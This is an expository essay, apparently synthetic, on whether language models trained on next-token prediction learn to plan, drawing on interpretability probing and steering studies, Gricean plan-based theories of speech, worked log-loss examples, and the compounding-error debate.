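# Whether next-token predictors learn to plan from the planning in human-written text

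## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained only to predict how a text continues from its beginning. People wrote most of that text and planned much of it. A lawyer, for example, builds a brief around the conclusion it has to reach, and a poet chooses a rhyme and writes toward it. Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns to predict such writing also learns to plan, and in what sense.

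Two lines of verse illustrate the problem. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, printed them in an account of how its model writes poetry: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it / His hunger was like a ...". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a carrot. "Rabbit" does both, but only if the words before it have made room for an animal. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version in which the second line ends on "habit" and the words leading up to it are different too: "His hunger was a powerful habit".

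Suppose a person had written the couplet and a model was trained to predict it one word at a time. The final word is fairly easy to predict, because the earlier words set it up and the model needs only some knowledge of rhyme and of which animals eat carrots. The words just after the line break are harder, because they depend on a rhyme that hasn't appeared yet. A model that had already worked out a few likely rhymes could give "like a starving" a somewhat higher probability than a model that had not. The dispute is about whether that advantage is large enough, and easy enough for training to find, to make models plan.

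### How a model learns from text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook splits into 27 tokens.

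The textbook's running example is the opening "So long and thanks for". An illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training scores the same probabilities with the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Here the text continues with "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A probability of 1 on the right token would give a loss of 0. Training averages these losses over every position in a batch of text and adjusts the network's weights to lower the average. The formula has no term for rhyme, argument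 or purpose, so knowledge of such things lowers the loss only where it raises the probability of a token that somebody actually wrote.

Jurafsky and Martin liken the procedure to a guessing game that goes back to the computer scientist Claude Shannon. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After a wrong guess, the first player gives the right word and the second guesses the next one. For example, someone who guessed "His dog" learns that the poet wrote "His hunger" and uses that to guess the third word. Training works the same way, through what researchers call teacher forcing. The model bases each prediction on the true text so far, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

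When a model generates text, no teacher supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model's own choices, good or bad, become the context for later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about planning often conflate training with generation. A model can learn to predict accurately and still go wrong when it has to build on its own mistakes. It can also fail to learn accurate prediction during training, which no change at the generation stage will fix.

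Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process each token in its own column of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another, called the hidden state at the token's position. Columns share information through attention. At every layer, each position receives a weighted sum of its own vector and those at earlier positions, using weights the model computes for that position. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this in a 2025 draft of their textbook with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" and could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". The attention weights at "it" are high for both "chicken" and "road", so the hidden state there can carry both readings forward.

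The model can attend only to words already in the text. So if the coming "rabbit" influences the choice of "starving", the model must have computed something about rabbits, or about the rhyme, from those words. Researchers look for plans in the hidden states at or before the point where the model produces "starving", because that information has to be there.

### Three grades of planning

Writers on language models apply the word "planning" to quite different abilities, and some of their disagreement comes from sliding between them.

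The weakest sense of planning is *anticipation*, in which the hidden states carry information about a word still to come. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", but it can predict the next word, "is", without information about any capital city.

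*Preparation* goes further, because the model produces its present words so that a later one will fit. Hanna and Ameisen use the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, so a model that reliably gets the article right needs some representation of the noun. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, makes the same point about "an astronomer" in a comment copied under the post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, and calls it planning on a very, very small scale.

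*Deliberation* is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. It means comparing courses of action and choosing one for its result. For example, a tenant writing to ask a landlord to delay a rent increase could open by mentioning ten years of punctual payment or a better offer from across the street. The tenant deliberates by imagining how the landlord would react to each opening and choosing the one more likely to win the delay. Another tenant might copy the same letter from a handbook, and a reader couldn't tell from the letter which tenant had deliberated.

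Evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next. A model can represent Austin at "Texas" without fitting other words to Austin, and its choice of "an" can depend on "accountant" without the model comparing accountants with bookkeepers. Even a persuasive letter from a model is weak evidence of deliberation, because the training text includes many letters whose human writers had already deliberated.

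### Latent planning

A model can write out a plan before acting on it, as chatbots often do when they work through a problem step by step. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning and distinguish it from implicit planning, in which the plan exists only in the hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen call the unwritten kind latent planning and set two conditions for it. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a token or concept that causes the model to output it later, beyond the very next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to output words that lead up to the later word and make it fit.

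Earlier studies often used a looser test, which counted a model as planning if a researcher could predict its future words from its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen object to this test with the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher who inspected the model at 4 could predict 8 and 10 as well as 6, but the model does nothing at 4 to prepare for 10. Each number follows from the one before, and the later ones are predictable only because the rule is so simple.

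Hanna and Ameisen's definition covers preparation but not deliberation. Forward planning is anticipation with an added causal requirement, and backward planning is preparation. Neither condition requires comparing alternatives, so a model could meet both in every sentence it writes without ever deliberating. They also describe planning in general as reasoning about which actions would achieve a goal, which is more than the two conditions test.

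### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about what a model went on to write, such as its rhyme word, from the model's hidden states alone. Researchers collect these states by running the model on many prompts and saving the states at a chosen layer and position. If the probe does well on new prompts, the hidden states contain the fact, but the model may not use it to produce the word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) describe how this could happen: a position that attends strongly to an earlier rhyme word will pick up information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it.

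Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers change those states while the model is generating text and observe the effect on the output. For example, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at a single token of a new prompt. Activation patching is similar, but replaces a hidden state with one from a different prompt. Nothing else about the run changes, so a systematic shift in a later word must come from the altered state. If the words before it also shift toward ones that suit the new ending, that is evidence of backward planning.

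Probing and steering can give conflicting results. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a short story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than one in ten cases, and most of the time the animal did not change. This may be because the words before the animal did little to lead up to it. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious. Ma and Rui found a similar gap between probing and patching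 for rhymes in all but one of the models they patched.

Interventions also have limits. If swapping a representation doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still be using the same information at a position the researchers did not touch. If an enlarged vector does change the behaviour, this shows that the model's later computations respond to the vector, but doesn't fully show that they rely on it when nobody interferes. It helps to also remove the representation and check whether the behaviour disappears. Hanna and Ameisen run both kinds of test on the "accountant" sentences, setting the relevant features to zero in some runs and multiplying them by five in others.

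### Two views, and a complication

On one view, predicting planned text well requires planning. Olah argues that training gives a model an incentive to work out "astronomer" before it produces the preceding "an", and that predicting the next word really well takes much more than the phrase "predicting the next word" suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that a training goal does not dictate the mechanism that training produces. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans do mathematics without thinking about reproduction.

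The opposing view is that scoring one token at a time puts too little pressure on a model to look ahead, or the wrong kind of pressure. Bachmann and Nagarajan report a growing belief that a next-token predictor is merely an impressive "improv artist". They argue more narrowly that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning tasks in which it must work out a later token before it can choose an earlier one.

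Both sides can agree that next-token prediction can in principle express any pattern in text, planned or not, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. They disagree about what models learn in training.

Chatbots' skill at planning cannot settle this question, because next-token prediction on ordinary text is only the start of their training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. The first, pre-training, is long and produces a base model. Instruction tuning then continues with the same log loss on a collection of requests and suitable responses. Finally, preference alignment uses reinforcement learning or a related method to make the model favour responses that people preferred. Many developers add further reinforcement learning for reasoning. Everything after pre-training is called post-training, and an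 ability in a public model may come from any of these stages.

When developers also release the base model, researchers can compare it with the tuned one. Hanna and Ameisen did this for the Qwen-3 family of open models. The base models did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", so this small piece of preparation does not depend on post-training. The other test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on a number still to come. The base models could work out that one dog remained, but only the tuned models came to produce "is" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since choosing an article resembles the text of pre-training, while the dog problem involves mathematics, on which instruction tuning concentrates.

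## Why predicting human writing may require modelling the writer's plan

The argument that next-token prediction teaches planning starts from the people who wrote the training text. It has four premises:

1. Writers have aims and choose their words to serve them.
2. Those choices leave regularities that run across long stretches of text, because one aim shapes both the opening and the end.
3. A predictor that infers the aim from the opening can put more probability on the words that follow, which lowers its log loss.
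4. Enough training finds whatever lowers the log loss.

If all four are true, a well-trained model infers what writers are trying to do. The argument's supporters usually think the model also works out how a writer would achieve that aim, which involves planning. This is a further step, because recognising an aim doesn't require knowing how to achieve it. For example, most people can recognise a sales pitch by its second sentence, but far fewer could write a good one.

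### Utterances as steps in a plan

The first premise dates back at least to 1957, when the philosopher Paul Grice discussed what it takes for a slammed door to communicate anger. The person on the other side has to realise that someone slammed it on purpose and wanted them to see that it was on purpose. If the wind slams the door, the noise is the same but nobody has communicated anything. Cohen and Perrault (1979) built this analysis into a formal planning system in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*.

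In their system, requesting and informing are actions, like moving across a room. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which for speech are mostly changes in what speaker and listener believe about each other. To build a plan, the system finds an action that would achieve the goal, then turns that action's unmet preconditions into new goals, a method programmers call backward chaining. Suppose a traveller wants to board a train but doesn't know the gate. Asking someone would help only if that person knows the gate, so the traveller walks to the information desk and asks there. A bystander hears the question but not the traveller's reasoning from the train back to the desk.

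Cohen and Perrault add that because people expect one another to plan like this, they can sometimes recognise each other's plans and help or obstruct them. A clerk who hears the question about the gate can guess that the traveller wants to catch the train and mention that it is running late.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied the same idea to language models in an online comment about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Gwern argued that agents with plans and desires wrote the training text, and that their plans create long-range correlations in it, which should lead a model to plan and chain backward too. If GPT-3 predicted each token without any inference about later ones, Gwern would expect it to get stuck, sometimes with no grammatical way to continue.

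Cohen and Perrault were more cautious about how speakers form plans. They described only which plans could lie behind an utterance, and they doubted that everyone plans in the same way. They also kept to conversations with a fixed practical task, such as buying something, where it is reasonable to assume that people plan what they say. Much of the text on the internet has a less definite purpose, so the first premise holds better for a legal brief than for a chat about the weather.

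### What knowing the aim is worth

The third premise has a simple mathematical form. Write g for an aim that the writer might have. Then

P(next | text) = Σ over g of P(g | text) × P(next | g, text)

The predictor calculates how likely the next piece of text would be under each aim the writer might have. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each one by the probability of that aim given the text so far.

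In a made-up collection of charity letters, 70% only inform donors about the charity's work and 30% solicit money. An anecdote about one person opens 10% of the informing letters and 60% of the soliciting letters. When a predictor is given a letter with this opening, the weight is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for informing and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for soliciting. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.25, gives a probability of 0.28 that the letter informs and 0.72 that it solicits.

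Suppose a direct appeal for money comes next in 5% of informing letters and 50% of soliciting ones. A predictor that ignored the anecdote would give the appeal a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185. A predictor that used it would give 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.374. If the appeal comes, the second predictor's log loss is 0.98 instead of 1.69, which is lower by about 0.70 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). If no appeal comes, its loss is about 0.26 nats higher than the first predictor's. Over many letters with this opening, its average loss is lower by about 0.10 nats per letter.

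However, a predictor could reach 0.374 without any notion of aims, by counting how often letters that open with an anecdote go on to make an appeal. The formula is an identity, so the count and the sum over aims must agree. More generally, a sufficiently complete table of which text follows which would include every effect of a writer's aim on the text.

With 1,000 kinds of opening and 1,000 kinds of continuation, the table needs a million entries, and most of those pairs would be too rare to count. If the continuation depends on the opening only through the writer's aim, a predictor with two aims needs only about 4,000 numbers, which record how often each aim produces each opening and each continuation. It can also make predictions for pairs it has never seen. This is a good reason to expect training to produce something that works like a representation of the writer's aim. But the representation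 described so far is only a label, such as "soliciting", with these frequencies attached, and it doesn't include any reasoning about why an anecdote makes people give.

### Authors inside a language model

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) also treats the training data as text from many writers. Each writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes text to carry it out. The training data contain only the text. Andreas argues that models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the model's output as a person's intentions influence what the person says.

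To illustrate the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by a single author, who is not named. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, about a third were consistent with an A author, a third with a B author, and the rest only with an author who believed both. A probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

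The second example uses real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a similar network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. As Andreas recounts, one neuron came to track whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the neuron at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

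In both cases, next-token training produced an internal representation of something unstated about the author, and changing that representation changed the output. Neither case involves a plan, though. The encyclopedia's authors list facts at random, with no conclusion to work toward, and a reviewer who dislikes a pair of trousers can complain about the seams and the colour in either order. The experiments support the first half of the argument, that the model infers something about the writer, but leave the second half open.

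In one of the failures Andreas also describes, a version of GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that the mother always made it for the narrator as a child. Each sentence is fine on its own, but no author with coherent beliefs would write both. Although models have improved a great deal since 2022, the example shows that a model can predict text fluently while modelling its author poorly.

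### Planning run in reverse

To plan as well as label an aim, the predictor needs a way to work out what someone with that aim would do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives a theory of how people do this when they watch someone move around. The observer assumes that the other person plans fairly well, then infers the goal that would explain their movements. In the theory, the probability of an action given a goal is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

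For example, suppose a walker wants to reach a point behind a wall. Going through a gap in the wall takes 8 steps and going around it takes 11. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the gap are exp(0.5 × 3) to 1, or about 4.5 to 1, so an observer should expect the walker to take it 82% of the time. With β = 2, the figure is 99.8%. If a builder then bricks up the gap, the observer should expect the walker to go around, even without having seen anyone walk there since the change. The observer can't get this forecast from records of past walks alone and has to find the shortest remaining route, which is the same planning problem the walker faces.

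Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of an agent moving through such mazes and asked which of three marked objects it was heading for. People's judgments depended on routes the agent had not taken. When the agent started around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for an object it could have reached faster through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movements did not make that object seem less likely. The model that fitted best in this experiment assumed that the agent planned efficiently and occasionally changed its goal.

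The researchers also tested a crude alternative, in which the observer assumes that the agent wants whatever object it last moved toward. For many paths, this shortcut gives the same answer as inverse planning, so they had to include more complicated paths to tell the two apart. A persuasive letter from a language model poses the same problem, because it may reflect planning or only familiarity with such letters.

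Baker and colleagues mention two ways to obtain the probability of an action given a goal. One is to estimate it from a large dataset of observed actions. The other is to derive it from the principle that agents pursue their goals efficiently, which works in new situations and doesn't need the dataset. Language models are trained on such a dataset. Tenants have presumably written thousands of letters that ask a landlord for more time and mention years of punctual payment, and a model can learn this pattern from them. But if a tenant has often paid late and once repaired the landlord's roof for free, there may be no similar letter to learn from. To predict how this tenant's letter opens, the model has to estimate which facts would help the tenant's case, which is much closer to planning. The argument that models learn to plan from human text is therefore strongest where the writer's aim is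 clear and the situation is unusual.

A model could write the couplet about the carrot from ordinary word statistics, without planning the rhyme. Lines that follow a mention of a carrot probably contain more words about hunger and animals than usual. The model could therefore write "His hunger was like a starving" and only then predict "rabbit", because no other word fits both the sense and the sound. To rule this out, a researcher would have to keep the subject the same, change the rhyme, and see whether the middle of the line changes too.

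### A small test with "a" and "an"

Gwern tried a smaller test on GPT-3, using the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. Gwern described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo and had GPT-3 complete a sentence that stopped just before the article. GPT-3 preferred "a", which is correct before "tiger". When Gwern forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger", though it had given "an" a low probability.

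The other prompt described a clever orange-coloured great ape from Indonesia. Gwern expected GPT-3 to favour "a" over "an" by about 95 to 5 if it followed the general frequency of the two articles, and to favour "an" by about 95 to 5 if it had inferred "orangutan". The result was 55 to 45 in favour of "a", and GPT-3 went on to write "orangutan" after either article. Gwern's explanation is that writers disagree about which article to use with this noun. A search found "a orangutan" even on the sites of National Geographic and the WWF. A model that predicted the noun with certainty could therefore still give both articles substantial probability.

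Suppose an article is certain to come next, and that it is "a" 95% of the time and "an" 5% of the time. A model that relies on these frequencies has a loss of 0.05 nats when the word is "a" and 3.00 nats when it is "an", or 0.20 nats on average. A model that is certain of the noun, and of the article that goes with it, has no loss. Knowing the noun in advance therefore reduces the loss by at most 0.20 nats per article on average, though by far more in the rare cases that call for "an". GPT-3 gave "an" a probability of 45%, so its loss would have been 0.80 nats if "an" came next, which is 2.20 less than if it had relied on the general frequencies.

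If one word in forty is an indefinite article, the average reduction in loss over a whole text is only 0.005 nats per word. But almost every document contains indefinite articles, so a model has a great many chances during training to learn to choose between "a" and "an". Legal briefs are less common, and their arguments are structured in many different ways, so success with "a" and "an" is weak evidence of how easily models learn to make longer plans.

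Gwern points out that the test's two prompts differ in more than the noun they lead to, so phrases such as "great ape" might make one article more likely through simple word statistics, without the model inferring the noun. A cleaner experiment would use the same prompt each time, except for one artificial token that determines whether the final word starts with a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem in their later study of the circuit behind "a" and "an" in Qwen-3 by changing the model's internal states instead of the prompt.

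### When predicting is harder than writing

Another argument for the fourth premise is that predicting what somebody will write can demand much more ability than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. For example, someone can pick a phrase, compute its cryptographic hash and post the hash followed by the phrase. The hash is a string of characters that a standard program can compute from the phrase in a moment, but recovering the phrase from the hash is practically impossible. A predictor that has seen only the hash would have to do this to predict the phrase. Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce, because a person may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token.

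Predicting planned text such as the carrot couplet is a milder version of the hash problem, because the predictor has to forecast the effects of the poet's decision before that decision appears in the text.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepts that a model's ability need not stop at the human level but rejects part of the reasoning. The commenter argues that we can infer very little about what a system with limited resources will learn from what the loss would ideally favour, just as we can't infer that people can predict winning lottery numbers from the fact that some try. Brains and language models both have limited computation, and a difficult inference that improves predictions only slightly may not justify the computation it requires. The commenter distinguishes a person's random errors, which are hardly worth predicting, from systematic ones, which a predictor can often forecast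 most simply by emulating the process that caused them. The same reasoning should apply to plans, since where planning affects a writer's words in a regular way, doing some of the planning itself may be the way for a model to predict them with the least computation.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant the essay only to refute the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A later commenter complained that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the argument supports only a claim about their training task. The fourth premise has the same gap, because showing that planning would lower the loss doesn't show that training will produce it.

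In another exchange under the essay, a commenter describes a case where training should produce much less planning. Suppose a model has to write a hash first and then a phrase that matches it. It could generate valid pairs by coming up with some phrases internally, computing their hashes, and then printing one of the hashes followed by its phrase. But training scores the model on predicting pairs that people wrote, and their phrases would almost never be among the ones the model had come up with. The model does better to treat all possible hash characters as equally likely, which gives a loss of ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, per character if there are 64 of them. When it later generates text, it prints a meaningless hash followed by an unrelated phrase.

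Rhymes are different because the writer has few options. Not many words rhyme with "grab it" and fit a poem about a carrot, so a model that considers a handful of them has a good chance of including the poet's choice. Planning ahead lowers the loss only if the model can predict the writer's plan reasonably often, so being able to make a good plan of its own is not enough.

Learning by prediction also doesn't rule out planning. Astral Codex Ten points to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly trying to predict its next sensory input, and humans plan all the time. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* finds that language models fit a related theory of the brain fairly well, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. Through that loop, a child soon learns when a plan was bad.

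### What perfect prediction would reveal

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, ask what a predictor that made no mistakes could learn from text about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In their simplest case, a speaker picks sentences at random from those they believe. After "I have two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because they must believe both. If the second sentence did not follow from the first, some speakers who said the first would not believe the second, so on average it would be less likely than a repetition. Someone who knew only the probabilities could therefore work out which sentences entail which.

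Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore turn to a speaker in the spirit of Grice, who tries to tell the listener something new without wasting words. The probability of a text is proportional to exp(α × information − cost), which has the same form as the rule for the walker in the maze. They prove that sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

P(x then y) / P(x then end) = P(y then y) / P(y then end)

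where "end" means that the speaker stops. Roughly speaking, y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. So a fact about meaning that nobody wrote down can be recovered from probabilities alone, provided that the speakers were cooperative in this sense.

An actual corpus gives much less. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test by counting would take about 10 billion four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. With ten-word sentences, it would take ten million times as much data. Counting is impractical at that scale, so a model would have to generalise from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't.

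*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama family. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, and on the broad benchmarks, models that were better at predicting text generally separated them more clearly. But speakers who avoid redundancy should rarely state what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be less probable than others. The models instead gave them a higher probability, except in some special cases such as sentences built around "and" and "or".

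The researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in samples from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews already followed from the five sentences before them. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences less than once in ten thousand. People repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. The models had learned this habit from the text, whereas the theory of an efficient speaker got the direction wrong. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can learn consequences of writers' purposes. It also suggests that an accurate predictor of human writing will not closely resemble an ideal planner, because human writers don't either.

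### Plans that finished text leaves open

Even perfect prediction would not always reveal the writer's plan. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on facts, intentions and goals outside the text, and that a model's training data contains only the continuation someone happened to write, not the others they might have written. After the charity's anecdote, even the best possible prediction leaves a 28% chance that the letter is meant only to inform. More training can make that estimate more accurate, but it can't remove the uncertainty about which kind of letter this is.

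Finished text also omits most of the work that went into it. *Process vs. Product* argues that models are poorly suited to exploratory work because developers train them on completed books, not on the writing and editing that produced those books. A lawyer may try three orders for the points in a brief, but only one appears in the filing. A model trained on the filing can learn what a well-ordered brief looks like without learning anything about how to compare one order with another.

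In the previous section, one tenant deliberated over a letter and another copied the same letter from a handbook. If every tenant's letter matched the handbook's, a model that reproduced the deliberation and a model that had memorised the handbook would have the same log loss, however long they were trained. Log loss can favour the deliberating model only when tenants face situations that the handbook doesn't cover and therefore write something different.

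## Whether next-token loss is a short-horizon objective

Next-token loss is not a short-horizon objective, because the scores on single tokens add up to a score on the whole text. It can seem like one because each token is scored separately. A lawyer writes an opening paragraph to lead to a conclusion, for example, but a model's score on the opening depends only on the words in the opening. The harder problem is how a model that has learned imperfectly behaves when it has to continue its own writing.

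### From single tokens to whole texts

Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

−log P(text) = −log P(token 1) − log P(token 2 | token 1) − log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

For every text and every model, the summed next-token log loss on the right-hand side equals the loss on the left-hand side, which is what the model would get if it assigned a probability to the entire text at once.

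The loss on an early word already depends on how well the model predicts the poet's plan. In the couplet about the carrot, suppose that 60% of poets who have written "His hunger was" plan to end on "rabbit" and continue "like a starving rabbit", while the other 40% plan to end on "habit" and continue "a powerful habit". A predictor that matches these frequencies gives "like" a probability of 0.6 and every later word in that ending a probability of 1. Its loss on the rabbit ending is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, all of it at "like". A predictor that didn't use the rhyme until the last word might treat fifty words as equally likely after "was", and its loss at "like" would then be 3.91 nats.

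The same addition works for a model's distance from human writers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss that a model has compared with a perfect predictor. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use an exact formula for whole sequences:

KL(human texts ‖ model's texts) = Σ over positions of the average KL(human next token ‖ model's next token)

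The average at each position is over beginnings that people wrote. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model gives the right probabilities after every beginning that people write. When such a model generates text from its own output, it produces exactly the mixture of texts that people produce, including the 60% of couplets that build up to a rabbit. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction, and the argument applies to planned text as much as to any other.

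A perfect predictor would not have to choose a rhyme before writing "like", though. Its probabilities must reflect how often poets choose each rhyme, but the random draw between "like" and "a" can determine which rhyme it uses. Reproducing planned text exactly therefore requires information about the plans writers might have, but not commitment to one of them.

The defence also does not guarantee that training will find the perfect predictor, because real networks and their training sets are finite. Xu and colleagues prove that the divergence due to limited data can grow in proportion to sequence length, whatever the learning method. Doubling the length may then require twice as many training sequences to reach the same total divergence.

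### The compounding-error objection

The formula for the divergence averages over beginnings that people wrote, but a model that generates text has to continue beginnings of its own. The computer scientist Yann LeCun bases a well-known objection on this. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

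P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability that 200 tokens are all correct is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts the half-life, the length at which this probability falls to one half, at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and about 700 for 0.1%. Even a model with the 0.1% rate would rarely finish a long legal brief without a mistake.

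Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a related problem in 2010, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. If a self-driving car strays a little from the expert's line, its cameras show the road from an angle that none of the recordings include, so its next action is likely to be worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain how this can make the program's total shortfall against the expert grow with the square of the task's length. A longer task has more steps where the first mistake can happen and more points to lose after it. For example, suppose a learner earns one point per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, and errs with probability 0.001 at each step. It loses about 5 points on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200.

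### Do errors really compound like this?

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But if a single error ruins the answer, the calculation hardly needs independence. By the chain rule, the probability of getting every token right is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right given that all earlier ones were right. Errors that follow the first mistake don't affect this product, so the formula only needs the error rate after correct tokens to stay constant.

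Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words with integers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

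The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer in it was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. When they planted wrong answers in the record, accuracy dropped further, and larger models were no less susceptible. Both findings are evidence against a constant error rate, but neither weakens the objection. Models that reasoned in writing before they answered did much better. Planted errors didn't affect them, and the strongest, a version of GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

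Something similar happens when base models write ordinary text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generated. For a perfect predictor these would be equal. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy kept rising. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, had already seen entropy rise this way in GPT-2 and an older recurrent network.

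Large models drifted about as fast as small ones on articles and stories, but moderately more slowly on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that models occasionally produce something so rare that it appeared only once in training, and that this disrupts the text that follows. Human language contains so many rare items that extra data removes the problem very slowly. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy but raises the log loss on human text. A chatbot can therefore stay coherent over a long answer even if its base model would have drifted.

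The objection is weaker where there are many right answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the formula assumes a single correct response, while LeCun's assumes a set of them, and e differs greatly between the two. A model that writes "a powerful habit" where the poet wrote "like a starving rabbit" differs from the poet at the first word but has made no error. For open-ended writing, e should count only tokens after which no good continuation remains, and nobody can calculate how often those occur from the log loss.

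Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context, and they expect errors on the rest to become negligible. This alone doesn't make a long text likely to be free of errors. If a 200-token text has 18 key tokens, and the same two expected errors all fall on those, each key token has an error rate of 0.11 and the probability of a perfect text is still only 0.12. That probability decays more slowly with length only if key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that they do, but have not fitted their model to measurements.

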